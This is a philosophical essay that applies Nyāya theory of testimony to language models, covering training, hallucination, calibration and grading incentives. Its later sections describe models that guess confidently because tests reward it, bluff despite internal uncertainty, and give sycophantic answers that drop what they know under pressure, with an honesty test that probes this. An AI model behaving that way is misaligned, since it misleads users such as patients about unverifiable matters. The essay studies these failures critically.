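# Nyāya's account of testimony and whether to believe what AI systems say

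## Knowledge from words in Nyāya, and how a language model comes to make a statement

Nyāya is a school of classical Indian philosophy that studies how people acquire knowledge and how they should argue. Its Sanskrit literature begins around the second century CE and continues into the modern period. Nyāya philosophers hold that the word of a trustworthy speaker is a source of knowledge in its own right, alongside seeing and reasoning. A woman who hears from a neighbour that the bridge is out can know it from the neighbour's words, without walking to the river or first working out that the neighbour is reliable.

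A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text and then train further to answer requests. People use these models to learn about medicines, tax rules and the contents of long documents, often without checking the answers. Do they gain knowledge this way, and are they entitled to believe what they read? The classical Nyāya authors had human and divine speakers in mind, so applying their theory of testimony to machines extends it.

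### The school and its critics

Most Nyāya authors before the fourteenth century wrote commentaries. The founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, is a collection of very short statements (sūtras) traditionally attributed to Gautama. According to Guha's *The Nyāya School of Indian Philosophy*, Vātsyāyana commented on the sūtras, Uddyotakara on Vātsyāyana, Vācaspati on Uddyotakara, and Udayana on Vācaspati. Gaṅgeśa instead wrote a treatise, the *Tattvacintāmaṇi* or *Jewel*, with one chapter for each source of knowledge. It became the school's central text and displaced the older commentaries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020).

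Freschi (2017), in *There is only “Philosophy”*, sorts the Indian schools by their view of testimony: the Buddhist epistemologists and the Vaiśeṣika school tried to reduce it to a more basic source of knowledge, usually inference, while Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā, the school of Vedic interpretation, treated it as independent. The schools also borrowed from one another. Graheli (2017), in *Bhaṭṭa Jayanta*, points out that Jayanta's defence of testimony reuses arguments of the Mīmāṃsā philosopher Kumārila.

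The dates below are approximate and mostly follow Das's *Gaṅgeśa on Epistemic Luck* (2021) and Picascia's *Our epistemic dependence on others* (2023). Scholars disagree about some of them by a century or more. Guha puts Vātsyāyana in the second century and Jayanta in the tenth, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* puts Jayanta in the eighth and Śrīharṣa in the eleventh.

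| Author or text | Date (CE) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| *Nyāya-sūtra* (Gautama) | around the 2nd century | Founding text, with the list of sources and the definition of testimony |
| Vātsyāyana | 4th or 5th century | Oldest surviving commentary; describes the trustworthy speaker |
| Dignāga | 6th century | Buddhist critic; treats knowledge from words as a kind of inference |
| Uddyotakara | 6th century | First Nyāya reply to Dignāga |
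| Dharmakīrti | 7th century | Buddhist critic; doubts that listeners can tell who is trustworthy |
| Kumārila | 7th century | Mīmāṃsā critic; holds that awareness carries its own claim to truth |
| Jayanta | late 9th century | Separates having knowledge from confirming that one has it |
| Vācaspati | 9th or 10th century | Explains why a source of knowledge never yields error |
| Udayana | 10th or 11th century | Requires something positively right in the causes of knowledge |
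| Śrīharṣa | 12th century | Advaita Vedānta critic; attacks Nyāya's definitions |
| Gaṅgeśa | 14th century | Moves the weight from the speaker's knowledge to the sentence and the listener |

### The four sources

Sūtra 1.1.3 of *The Nyaya-Sutras of Gautama with the Bhasya of Vatsyayana*, translated into English by Jha, lists four sources of knowledge (*pramāṇa*): perception, inference, comparison and words. The next sūtras define each in turn, and Vātsyāyana's commentary gives examples.

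Perception arises from contact between a sense and its object, and the resulting awareness must be free of error and doubt. Someone who mistakes the shimmer over hot summer ground for water is in error, and someone who sees something rising in the distance but cannot tell whether it is smoke or dust is in doubt. Inference works from a sign. A person who has learned that smoke comes with fire sees smoke on a hill and concludes that there is fire there. Nyāya limits comparison to learning what a word refers to. Someone hears that a *gavaya*, a kind of buffalo, looks like a cow, later sees such an animal, and realises that this is what the word means.

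Vātsyāyana holds that two sources of knowledge can sometimes reach the same object. A trustworthy person tells a listener that there is a fire somewhere. The listener walks towards it, sees smoke and infers the fire, then arrives and sees it. Other objects can be known through only one source. An ordinary person can only infer the cause of the thunder he hears, sees his own hand without needing to infer it, and learns only from the Veda that a certain sacrifice leads to heaven. Vātsyāyana ranks perception first because the wish to know is satisfied only when one sees the thing. But this ranking concerns the inquirer's satisfaction, and in his example the listener is aware of the fire from the moment of being told.

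### Why there is no false testimony

In Nyāya, a source of knowledge by definition produces only true awareness. Philosophers call a term used this way factive. Picascia quotes Vācaspati's formula that "a knowledge source does not deviate from its object". This usage is stricter than ordinary English, which allows that a good witness or good eyesight sometimes leads people wrong. For Nyāya, a man who takes a rope for a snake has been misled by an imitation of perception rather than by perception itself. Likewise, a false statement does not count as testimony.

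Udayana gave the idea a causal form. As Das explains, many Nyāya authors took an instrument in the strict sense to be a cause whose effect must follow at once. On this view, an instrument of knowledge always produces an episode of knowledge when it operates, so a process that yields truth 99 times in 100 is not reliable enough to qualify. Such a process is instead a mixture of genuine operations and imitations that look alike from outside.

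A definition cannot make anyone safer from error, and Nyāya authors do not claim that this one does. People can mistake an imitation for a real source, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Gaṅgeśa describes the position as infallible sources together with fallible people. When a belief turns out false, the strict definition leads a Nyāya author to ask which process imitated a source and what was wrong with it.

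This usage has a consequence for machines that does not appear in any Nyāya text. Suppose a language model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. Nyāya has no category for a source of knowledge with a five per cent error rate, so the score does not make the model one. The five false answers were not testimony. For the other 95, we would still need to know what produced the reader's awareness and whether that process was of the right kind.

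Nyāya assesses episodes of awareness (*jñāna*), which are mental events such as seeing, concluding, remembering, doubting, or understanding a sentence. An episode of knowledge (*pramā*) is a true awareness that is newly acquired. Das contrasts it with the modern notion of a state of knowing. In the modern sense, a student who learned last year that Lisbon lies west of Madrid still knows it while asleep. The Nyāya term covers only the event of learning it, so recalling the fact in an examination doesn't count, because the student had already acquired it. *On the Presentational Unity of Knowing in Nyāya* uses the word "knowing" for such an event, to distinguish it from the state. Standing beliefs still matter, but their epistemic status depends on the awareness that first formed them.

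So when someone reads a chatbot's answer, the awareness to assess is the one that arises in the reader, whether or not the machine is aware of anything. Nyāya philosophers came to disagree about whether a speaker must also have known what the listener learns.

### Sūtra 1.1.7 and the word "testimony"

Gautama defines testimony in two Sanskrit words, *āptopadeśaḥ śabdaḥ*. Jha translates this as "The assertion of a reliable person is 'word'". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has "Testimony is the (true) statement of an expert", where "(true)" makes explicit that a false statement does not count as testimony. A translation closer to *upadeśa*, which means instruction, would be "testimony is the teaching of a trustworthy speaker". Vātsyāyana describes the trustworthy speaker (*āpta*) as someone who knows the matter and wants to convey it as it is.

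"Testimony" is only a rough translation of *śabda*. The Sanskrit word ordinarily means sound or word, and as a source of knowledge it deliberately covers everything people learn by understanding language, including a stranger's directions, a remark at dinner, a textbook and scripture. The English word suggests a witness reporting what he saw. It also applies to lies, which don't count as *śabda* in the technical sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya*, Uddyotakara held that this source reaches further than any other, and far beyond what one person could perceive or infer alone.

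"Testimony" is the wrong translation for Mīmāṃsā, whose philosophers held that the Veda has no author, so its words give knowledge without anyone having testified. The word is less misleading in Nyāya, whose philosophers insisted that sentences come from someone who means to communicate, and therefore held that God is the author of the Veda. This old theological disagreement is about whether words can give knowledge without a speaker.

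### Having knowledge and finding out that one has it

Two questions recur in the Nyāya literature: what makes an awareness an episode of knowledge (production), and how a person finds out that it is one (ascertainment). Much of the trouble in debates about trust comes from confusing them.

Guha's example of testimony is a report from a man named John that there is water in a certain well. Elsewhere Guha uses quenched thirst as the sign that an awareness of water was correct. The two examples can be combined. A thirsty traveller asks for water, and John, who drew some that morning, points out the well. The traveller understands and believes him. If John is trustworthy, the traveller knows at that moment that there is water in the well. Ten minutes later the traveller drinks from it and concludes that the earlier awareness was knowledge. The drink settles ascertainment but has no bearing on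 production, because the awareness had its causes, good or bad, before the traveller set off.

Now suppose the well is dry and John is lying, but the traveller trusts and understands him exactly as before. In that case the traveller never had knowledge, and the empty bucket only reveals this.

Nyāya authors call the later finding confirmation (*nirṇaya*). Jayanta writes, in Picascia's translation, that "verifying the speaker's credibility does not convert one's testimonial belief into knowledge". In modern terms, Nyāya denies that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. Buddhist critics wanted the listener to have independent evidence before counting anything as knowledge from words. Nyāya authors replied that these critics had confused whether the listener knows something with whether the listener knows that they know it.

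Success in action can confirm that an awareness is knowledge. In a comment quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modern translator of Gaṅgeśa's *Jewel* gives the example of a person who infers that their awareness of water was knowledge because otherwise they would not now be drinking. Identifying the source can also provide confirmation, as when the traveller learns that John looks after the well and has no reason to lie. Both routes are inferences that rely on something besides the original awareness.

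Kumārila and his followers disagreed on both questions. On production, they held that the ordinary causes of an awareness are enough to produce knowledge so long as nothing is wrong with them. Udayana also required a merit (*guṇa*), something positively right with them. Das explains that this mattered to Mīmāṃsā because a Veda without an author cannot owe its authority to an author's merits. On ascertainment, Mīmāṃsā philosophers argued that we recognize knowledge as knowledge without separate confirmation. Gaṅgeśa answered that nobody could then doubt an awareness that was knowledge, and people do. He allowed exceptions, such as seeing a piece of fruit in one's own palm.

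Gaṅgeśa's argument works well against strict self-certification, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that people may treat an awareness as true until they have a reason to doubt it. Nyāya authors accepted that claim themselves, because they needed it to escape a regress. The second-century Buddhist Nāgārjuna had objected that if every piece of knowledge must be certified, so must each certification, without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vātsyāyana replied that people do sometimes identify the source of what they know, and then go about their business without certifying that identification.

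### How a language model produces a statement

We can explain how a person came to make a statement in familiar terms, by what the speaker saw, wanted and said, but to explain a language model's statement we have to look at how the model was made.

The process works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. During the first stage of training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in some existing text, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the actual token becomes slightly more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training drives down the sum

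−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the network gave low probability to the tokens that really came. Training repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company's 2026 description of that model, lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data that people or programs made for the purpose.

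To produce a sentence, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again and repeats. At this first stage, truth affects the probabilities only indirectly. Many texts give the boiling point of water at sea level as 100 degrees Celsius, so that number becomes very probable after the right words. If the training text contains nothing about the birthday of an obscure nineteenth-century clerk, the network still assigns probabilities to dates, and the program can pick one. The result is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis.

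Developers then train the model further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the model so that answers with high predicted ratings become more probable. Where software can check a result, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, the check replaces the human rating. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts to survey the field, found that improvements increasingly come from training after the initial stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Hallucinations have also become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

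Raters and checking programs can reward only what they can detect. A rater who looks up every reference will push a model towards citing real ones, but one who judges by tone and layout will reward invented references just as readily.

Many systems add material to the model's input when they answer. With retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds, so the model continues a text that already contains them. With tools, the model's output can start a calculation, a database query or a piece of code, and the system adds the result to the input. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, for instance, cover agentic search, in which the model itself directs a series of searches.

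The same sentence can therefore have different origins. "The museum closes at five" may come from the model's weights alone, and so from text that was perhaps years old at the time of training. It may come from the museum's own page, which the system fetched a second earlier, or the system may have fetched the page and the model misreported it. The wording may not show which of these happened. A link to the page helps with ascertainment, because the reader can open it, but it does not settle production, since a system can attach a real link to a claim that the page does not support.

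### Statements the listener cannot check

The traveller could check the statement by walking to the well. Readers cannot check many statements from language models in this way, at least not before they have to decide whether to believe them. Here, a statement is unverifiable if the listener cannot check it by perception or inference at the time of that decision. What prevents the check varies from case to case, as does the remedy.

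Often a statement can be checked, but the check is too demanding for the particular user. A patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, or a tenant asks whether any clause in a ninety-page lease allows a rent increase. A pharmacist or a lawyer could answer quickly, but the patient lacks the training, and the tenant turned to the model to avoid reading the lease. Such statements are unverifiable only for a given person on a given occasion, and time, money or a knowledgeable friend can make them verifiable.

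Nobody can now check some other statements, such as claims about what a man who died alone was thinking in his last hour, or what the weather in Lisbon will be on a given day in 2060. Asking an expert does not help, because the expert cannot check them either. Forecasts become checkable when the day arrives, but some of these statements never will.

In sūtra 1.1.8, Gautama had already drawn a related distinction between words about things people perceive in this world and words about things they do not perceive here, such as heaven. Vātsyāyana explains that Gautama added the division so that nobody would restrict testimony to perceptible things. The lease belongs with the perceptible things because anyone can read its clauses. A dead man's last thoughts are closer to the imperceptible things, though they were ordinary events in this world and not sacred.

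Statements that a model makes about itself, such as "I am fairly confident of this", "I worked it out step by step" and "I searched the web before answering", fit neither side well. The user sees only the output, but the developer may have a log showing whether a search took place, and researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are right. It is unclear what anyone could observe to check a statement such as "I enjoy this kind of question". Listeners usually grant human speakers some authority on such matters, on the grounds that people have access to their own minds. Whether a language model has any comparable access to its own workings is in question, so this reason for believing a speaker cannot simply be applied to models.

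## The trustworthy speaker, and whether a language model is one

Vātsyāyana's reasons for believing a speaker concern what the speaker knows about the matter and why the speaker is telling others. They do not depend on the speaker's access to his own mind. Vātsyāyana gives these reasons in two places, in slightly different versions.

In his comment on sūtra 1.1.7, Vātsyāyana defines the trustworthy speaker, or *āpta*, as a teacher who has direct acquaintance with a thing and speaks because he wants to make it known as he saw it. He derives the word from *āpti*, which means attaining a thing, in the sense of becoming directly acquainted with it. An *āpta* is someone who acts on that acquaintance.

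Vātsyāyana's comment on sūtra 2.1.68 adds compassion to the requirements for a trustworthy speaker. In that sūtra, Gautama defends the Veda by comparing its authority to that of medical texts and of spells against poison, and he traces the authority of all of them to the people who taught them. Vātsyāyana says these teachers are trustworthy because they know things directly, feel compassion for living beings, and want to describe things as they are.

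In Jha's translation of the *Nyaya-Bhasya*, where this sūtra is number 69, Vātsyāyana describes the teacher as thinking that these poor creatures are ignorant and can learn only through instruction. They cannot act well, he thinks, until they know what to seek and what to avoid, and nobody else will help them. So he decides to tell them about things as he knows them.

In this account, compassion explains why a speaker chooses to speak and why he picks one subject over another, which the other two conditions do not explain. A physician may know that a plant is poisonous and wish to be accurate whenever he speaks, but without compassion he may still let a stranger eat it, either saying nothing or talking about something else.

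Vātsyāyana does not reserve trust for sages, even though the theory served to defend scripture. His comment on 1.1.7, as rendered in *Nyayadarsana* (Tarkavagisa, 1967), applies the definition equally to the seer, the noble and the *mleccha*, a word for people without Vedic practices that translators give as "barbarian" or "foreigner". In the comment on 2.1.68 he adds that much worldly business depends on the word of trustworthy people, and that ordinary speakers must meet the same three conditions. A foreign trader who knows where the ford is and wants the traveller to get across safely is an *āpta* about the ford, while a learned priest who has never been to the river is not.

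This remark does not by itself admit machines, because Vātsyāyana removes only birth, learning and religion from the test. The speaker must still know, care and want to tell, and whether a machine meets those conditions is in dispute.

### How direct the knowledge must be

Direct acquaintance is a strict requirement. Das points out that it seems to exclude a palaeontologist, who has made many good inferences about dinosaurs but has never seen one. Freschi notes that it also excludes chains of transmission. If one person sees something and tells a second, who tells a third, the second is reporting something they did not see. Islamic thinkers accepted and praised such chains. Freschi suggests that Nyāya authors may have been wary of them because a chain relies on memory, which they did not count as a source of knowledge.

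Uddyotakara largely kept Vātsyāyana's description, but Vācaspati reinterpreted it. On his reading, someone is "directly acquainted" with a thing if he has determined it through a firm source of knowledge. Inference is such a source, so the palaeontologist qualifies. Vācaspati also specifies that the things in question are those useful for gaining benefits and avoiding harms. According to Shah, in *Indian Logic Part 02*, Jayanta similarly understood direct knowledge as authentic awareness of any type, perceptual or not.

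The revision also allows chains of testimony. Tarkavagisa's edition explains Vācaspati's phrase as covering any of the four sources of knowledge, including testimony. A teacher who has learned from sound books how a city fell can then be a trustworthy speaker about its fall. But every step in the chain must be sound. If the teacher misread the book, her pupils learn nothing from her about the city, however well informed the book's author was. Language models take nearly all their material from text, so they could meet the knowledge condition only if chains are allowed.

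Jayanta also relaxed the condition on motive. He took the wish to tell as a sign that the speaker is free of attachment, that is, of the wants and loyalties that distort what people say. But he observed that no human being is entirely free of attachment, and the definition is supposed to fit sages, nobles and foreigners alike. So the speaker needs to be free of attachment only on the subject under discussion. For example, a merchant who lies about his prices can still be a good witness to the state of the road.

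After these changes, a speaker is trustworthy about particular matters rather than trustworthy or untrustworthy in general. Freschi finds the same idea in Józef Maria Bocheński, a twentieth-century logician who held that a person's authority extends only as far as their competence. For example, being a world expert in one branch of biology does not make someone an expert in all of science.

### Four faults

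Vācaspati read each phrase of Vātsyāyana's sentence as ruling out a way in which a knowledgeable person can fail a listener. "As he saw it" excludes someone who teaches the opposite out of malice. "Wish to make it known" excludes someone too selfish or indifferent to share what he knows. The word for "moved" implies that the wish has led to an effort, which excludes someone who wants to tell you but is too lazy to do it. "Teacher" excludes someone who physically cannot produce speech sounds.

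Later authors worked with a shorter list. Munsi's *Śrīharṣa Miśra’s critique of Trustworthiness* (2017) cites it from a Sanskrit commentary: error (*bhrama*), carelessness (*pramāda*), the wish to deceive (*vipralipsā*) and a defective organ (*karaṇāpāṭava*). Munsi translates the last item as a defect of the sense organs, but the corresponding fault in Vācaspati's analysis is a defect of the speech organ. *Karaṇa* means an instrument and can cover both. Either defect can lead a careful, honest speaker to pass on a falsehood. A man with bad eyes may report a goat as a dog, and a man with slurred speech may say "fifteen" and be heard as saying "fifty".

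The four do not include laziness or indifference, presumably because a speaker with those failings mostly stays silent and so gives the listener nothing false to believe.

### Śrīharṣa's objections

Śrīharṣa argued that nobody can say what a trustworthy speaker is. He belonged to Advaita Vedānta, a school that holds that only one reality, Brahman, ultimately exists. He wanted to show that Nyāya's definitions of worldly things fail by Nyāya's own standards, under which a definition must include every case it should and no others. Advaita authors allowed that sources of knowledge work well enough in everyday life, so his argument doesn't imply that people should stop relying on others for things like directions.

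Munsi sets out the argument as a series of proposed definitions and refutations. The first proposal is that a trustworthy speaker is someone who speaks of things as he has seen them, but this includes a man who mistakes mother-of-pearl for silver and reports silver. Under the second, the speaker must have seen the thing through a genuine source of knowledge, but a man who correctly sees a shell may still call it silver, by a slip of the tongue or in order to cheat. Under the third, he must describe the thing exactly as he came to know it. But someone who knows that a lake is full of water may say that it is full of water and fire, and part of his sentence satisfies the definition.

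If a trustworthy speaker must report exactly as much as he has come to know, almost nobody qualifies, because a person who sees a jar, a cloth and a building on a piece of ground will usually mention only one of them. The requirement might instead be that he never says anything he has not come to know. Śrīharṣa's counterexample is Yudhiṣṭhira, the king in the *Mahābhārata* famous for telling the truth. During the war Yudhiṣṭhira announced the death of Aśvatthāmā, "the man or the elephant", although he knew it was the elephant. If even Yudhiṣṭhira fails the test, ordinary speakers will fail it too.

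As a last resort, the defender calls a person trustworthy *in a given matter* when he describes that matter just as he came to know it. Śrīharṣa replies that this definition is too particular, because it picks out one speaker and one subject and gives no general rule.

He also considers defining testimony as the sentence of a speaker without faults. Nobody is free of all faults, and if "without faults" means without one particular fault, such as the wish to deceive, the definition does not deal with the others. A speaker with faults can also say something true. For example, a man who means to say "there is no jar" says "there is a jar" by accident, and there is one. The listener has a true awareness, and when he reaches for the jar he finds it.

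Nyāya has a good answer to much of this, and Jayanta had supplied the main part of it some three centuries earlier. If trustworthiness concerns only the matter at hand, Yudhiṣṭhira's deception counts against his word on Aśvatthāmā's death, but not necessarily against his word on everything else. Śrīharṣa's complaint about particularity then looks weak, because a definition can leave a place for any matter without naming a particular one. "S is trustworthy about M if S has determined M by a source of knowledge and wants to convey it as it is" is as general as "x is taller than y", which also has no truth value until the names are filled in. The sentence about the lake also stops being a problem, since it contains two claims and the speaker is trustworthy only about the water.

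Gaṅgeśa's formal definition goes further by leaving out the speaker's general character. It applies to one utterance at a time. In Das's translation, an utterance that counts as testimony "is produced by a true awareness" of its content.

Munsi also questions whether trustworthiness is a useful criterion. Only someone with first-hand knowledge of a subject can check whether another person has it, and even they can get it wrong. Suppose B knows 3,000 German words and A knows 300. B tests A on a few words that happen to be among the 300, A gets them all right, and B wrongly concludes that A knows German well.

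There are two replies. First, as Picascia explains, the listener need not apply the definition before believing. Second, the German test fails because of how B happened to choose the words. If A's 300 words all lie within B's 3,000 and B draws five at random, A will know all five only about once in 100,000 attempts, so a fair sample would have exposed A almost at once. People who test language models have a similar problem. Questions that are easy to write and mark tend to concern well-documented things, and a high score on those is weak evidence of how a model does on the rest.

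None of this deals with the jar case, in which the speaker said something true by accident. An early Nyāya author has to say that the listener did not gain knowledge from the slip, although his new belief was true and useful. Gaṅgeśa came to accept such cases as knowledge and denied that the speaker's knowledge is decisive.

### What a language model has to go on

Applying these conditions to machines again extends the theory. Most answers from a language model fail the conditions as Vātsyāyana words them, because the network has not seen the ford or examined the plant. The best candidate for an exception is an answer about text that a user or a program has put into the model's input. If the tenant pastes in the whole ninety-page lease, the clauses are present to the network in roughly the way they are present to a reader. It is doubtful that this amounts to acquaintance, and the model can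 still misreport the clauses.

Vācaspati's wording gives models a better chance of counting as trustworthy speakers. Many of the people who wrote the training text knew their subjects. When a model states the boiling point of water, its answer can be traced through textbooks to the chemists who measured it. In this case the chain also explains why the answer is correct. The texts agree because the measurements agree, and the network's probabilities follow the texts. The history teacher is connected to the fallen city in a similar way.

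But Vācaspati's speaker has *determined* the matter. The teacher can usually tell a date she read from one she is making up. If a model is to take her place in the chain, something in it has to mark that difference too, and the mark has to affect what the reader sees.

There is some evidence of such a mark. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80 per cent, for example, about 80 per cent of them are right. Kadavath and colleagues also found that these models could evaluate their own answers. A user who could see these probabilities and evaluations would know where to be careful.

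*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports a less encouraging finding, that models systematically overestimate the probability that they are right. The two findings may not conflict. Assigning probabilities to four given options is easier than composing an answer and stating a confidence level for it, and further training may worsen calibration that was initially good.

If the more favourable finding is correct, the network contains a signal that the answer is unreliable during some hallucinations, but still gives the reader a confident sentence. We would call this bluffing rather than plain ignorance if a human speaker did it.

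### Why training and grading reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the initial training on text and partly to the tests developers use to judge the resulting model.

For the initial training, they compare producing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. In the example of the obscure clerk's birthday, there are 365 sentences of the form "The clerk was born on such a date", leaving leap years aside. They are equally grammatical and plausible, but only one is true. If the training text does not mention the birthday, no pattern in it helps anyone pick out the true sentence. If a model always produced the true date, its users could pick out that sentence by looking at which one the model made probable. Training on that text therefore cannot produce such a model, and a model that gives a date will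 usually give a wrong one.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors arise from ordinary statistical pressure wherever a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, even when the software works properly and the training data contain no falsehoods. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* summarises their result, the error rate from initial training sets a lower limit on the rate of confident falsehoods.

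Later training could still teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is never worse. Over 365 questions like the one about the clerk, a model that always guesses scores one point more on average than a model that always answers "I don't know". It also makes about 364 false statements, which the tests don't penalize.

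Developers compete on such scores, so they select and adjust models to score well. Kalai and colleagues liken the resulting models to students who guess in a hard exam. They doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the old tests dominate the leaderboards, and want the people who run the existing tests to change the marking.

A little arithmetic shows what a change could do. Suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points. A guess then earns, on average,

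*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of three points, answering pays only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Below that, "I don't know" is the better move. The rule rewards a model for using whatever signal of uncertainty it has, although a model that overestimates its chances will still answer too often.

Human ratings create a similar pressure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, people who compare answers often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one. The network that developers train to predict these preferences picks up the same bias, so it can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. Using another language model as the grader makes this worse.

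Xu and colleagues (2024), whom *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites, prove a more sweeping result, that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a computable model and a computable function that gives the correct answers. Their result resembles Śrīharṣa's claim that no speaker is free of faults, and Jayanta's answer works here too. A patient doesn't need a speaker who is right about everything, only one who is right about these two medicines or says that he does not know. Xu and colleagues' definition counts even "I don't know" as a mismatch when a correct answer exists, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that is reliable on some subjects and silent on the rest.

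The incentive to guess damages trust more than the impossibility proof does. Readers can accept a source that has limits if they can see where the limits are. But when a model is rewarded for guessing, its answer about the clerk sounds just like its answer about boiling water, so readers can't see those limits.

### Agreement, honesty and accuracy

A speaker may know the truth and still mislead. The best-known such worry about language models is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its likely source is again human ratings of responses. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Sharma and colleagues on human raters' preference for responses that agree with them.

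Suppose a patient writes that he is fairly sure his two medicines are safe together and asks for confirmation. A "yes" would please him, but if the medicines interact, it may also put him in hospital. Vācaspati said that a trustworthy speaker talks about what helps people gain benefits and avoid harms, and by that standard the pleasing answer is worthless. The teacher Vātsyāyana describes starts from the thought that the listener does not know, and repeating the listener's own opinion to him would not teach him anything.

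We can't tell from a single wrong "yes", though, whether the model lacked good information about the medicines or had it and gave the agreeable answer anyway. To find out, a tester can first ask neutrally whether the two medicines are safe together, then ask again with some pressure, such as a user who hopes for a particular answer or an instruction to protect the sales of one of the medicines. If the model is wrong both times, it probably lacks the knowledge. If it is right the first time and wrong the second, it had the knowledge and the pressure changed its answer.

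The MASK benchmark, from 2025, separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. In this sense, a model is honest if it sticks to its answer under pressure, even when it is badly informed and the answer is wrong, and dishonest if it knows the right answer but drops it. This fits Nyāya surprisingly well, because Vātsyāyana also lists knowing the matter and wanting to convey it as separate conditions, and a speaker can meet one without the other.

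A weakness of the comparison is that it assumes the neutral answer shows what information the model has. If neutral answers vary with the wording of the question, a change under pressure may show only that the model is unstable. Repeating the neutral question several times helps with this.

It also matters why the answer changed. Freschi describes a man who believes that the Eiffel Tower is to his left. When a tourist asks the way, he checks his map and correctly says that it is to the right. He is justified in saying this, even though he does not believe it. A model may behave similarly when its weights favour a six o'clock closing time but the museum's own page lists five. Reporting five departs from the neutral answer, but for a good reason, because the page, like the map, is evidence about the matter, whereas the patient's hope is evidence only about the patient.

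### The four faults in a machine

Three of the four faults have fairly clear counterparts in language models. The wish to deceive is the difficult one.

| Fault | In a human speaker | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Takes a shell for silver and says so | Training has made a false statement probable, for instance because many texts repeat a myth |
| Carelessness | Means to say "no jar" and says "jar" | The program happens to pick an improbable wrong token, although the network favoured the right one |
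| Wish to deceive | Calls a shell silver in order to sell it | Disputed; the closest observable sign is a correct answer that turns false under pressure |
| Defective organ | Has poor eyesight or slurred speech | A bad scan or failed search spoils the input, or a technical fault cuts off the output |

Language models have a close counterpart to carelessness. If the network gives the right number a probability of 98 per cent and the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, about two answers in a hundred will contain a wrong number. The error in those two cases comes from the program's choice of token, not from a gap in the network, much as the man who meant to deny the jar went wrong in speaking. Developers can reduce such slips by having the program always take the most probable token, which also makes the output less varied.

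A wish to deceive is a desire, and in Nyāya a desire requires a self. Sūtra 1.1.10 lists desire, aversion, effort, pleasure, suffering and knowledge as the signs from which we infer a self. In Tarkavagisa's edition, Vātsyāyana reasons that desires are qualities, that qualities must reside in a substance, and that the substance in this case is the self. Within this framework, anyone who says that a model wanted to deceive a user therefore implies that there is a self that wanted to do so.

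The argument applies to good motives too, since compassion involves wanting others to do well, and the wish to convey things as they are is also a desire. A Nyāya philosopher who denies that language models have selves must therefore conclude that they are neither deceitful nor sincere.

### Whether training can take the place of compassion

Whether a language model is literally a trustworthy speaker may matter less than it seems. A reader wants to know whether the model will give false answers, and a trained disposition could determine that whether or not the model has a self.

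Nyāya offers some support for this way of thinking. Das observes that Nyāya philosophers typically treat epistemic virtues as causal factors that the production of knowledge requires, while some modern philosophers regard them as admirable traits of character. On the causal view, the definition includes compassion and sincerity because they lead a speaker who has found the truth to pass it on unchanged. If training produced a system that consistently reported what its sources support, and said so when they supported nothing, regardless of what the user hoped to hear, it would have the same effect. Vācaspati had already allowed a similar substitution when he let any firm source of knowledge stand in for direct acquaintance.

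Jennifer Lackey, a contemporary philosopher whom Freschi discusses, gives an example that supports the same conclusion. A biology teacher believes in creationism but teaches her class evolution, reliably and well. Lackey concludes that philosophers studying testimony should look at what speakers say, not what they believe. If the pupils can learn from a teacher who does not believe her own lesson, a reader can presumably learn from a system that believes nothing.

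The substitution goes too far, however, as an interpretation of early Nyāya. Vācaspati widened the ways a speaker may come to know, and Jayanta required freedom from attachment only regarding the matter at hand, but neither suggests that a speaker could do without knowledge or the wish to tell.

The more serious objection is that training rewards only what raters and checking programs can detect. A compassionate speaker cares about how things turn out for the listener, so she has a reason to tell the truth even when it is unwelcome or nobody will ever check. But where raters and programs cannot tell a true answer from a false one, nothing ties the trained disposition to honesty. Readers most need a trustworthy speaker for statements they cannot verify, and these are largely the statements that raters and programs cannot check either.

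Lackey's example of the teacher does not remove this difficulty. Her lessons are reliable because other people worked out the biology and wrote the textbooks, and because she sets her own opinion aside out of duty to her pupils. The case still involves knowledge and a motive much like the one Vātsyāyana requires, even though she does not believe in evolution herself. For a model, one would have to look for the knowledge and the motive in the people who wrote the training text and the people who trained it. Whether that makes the developers the real speakers is a separate problem.

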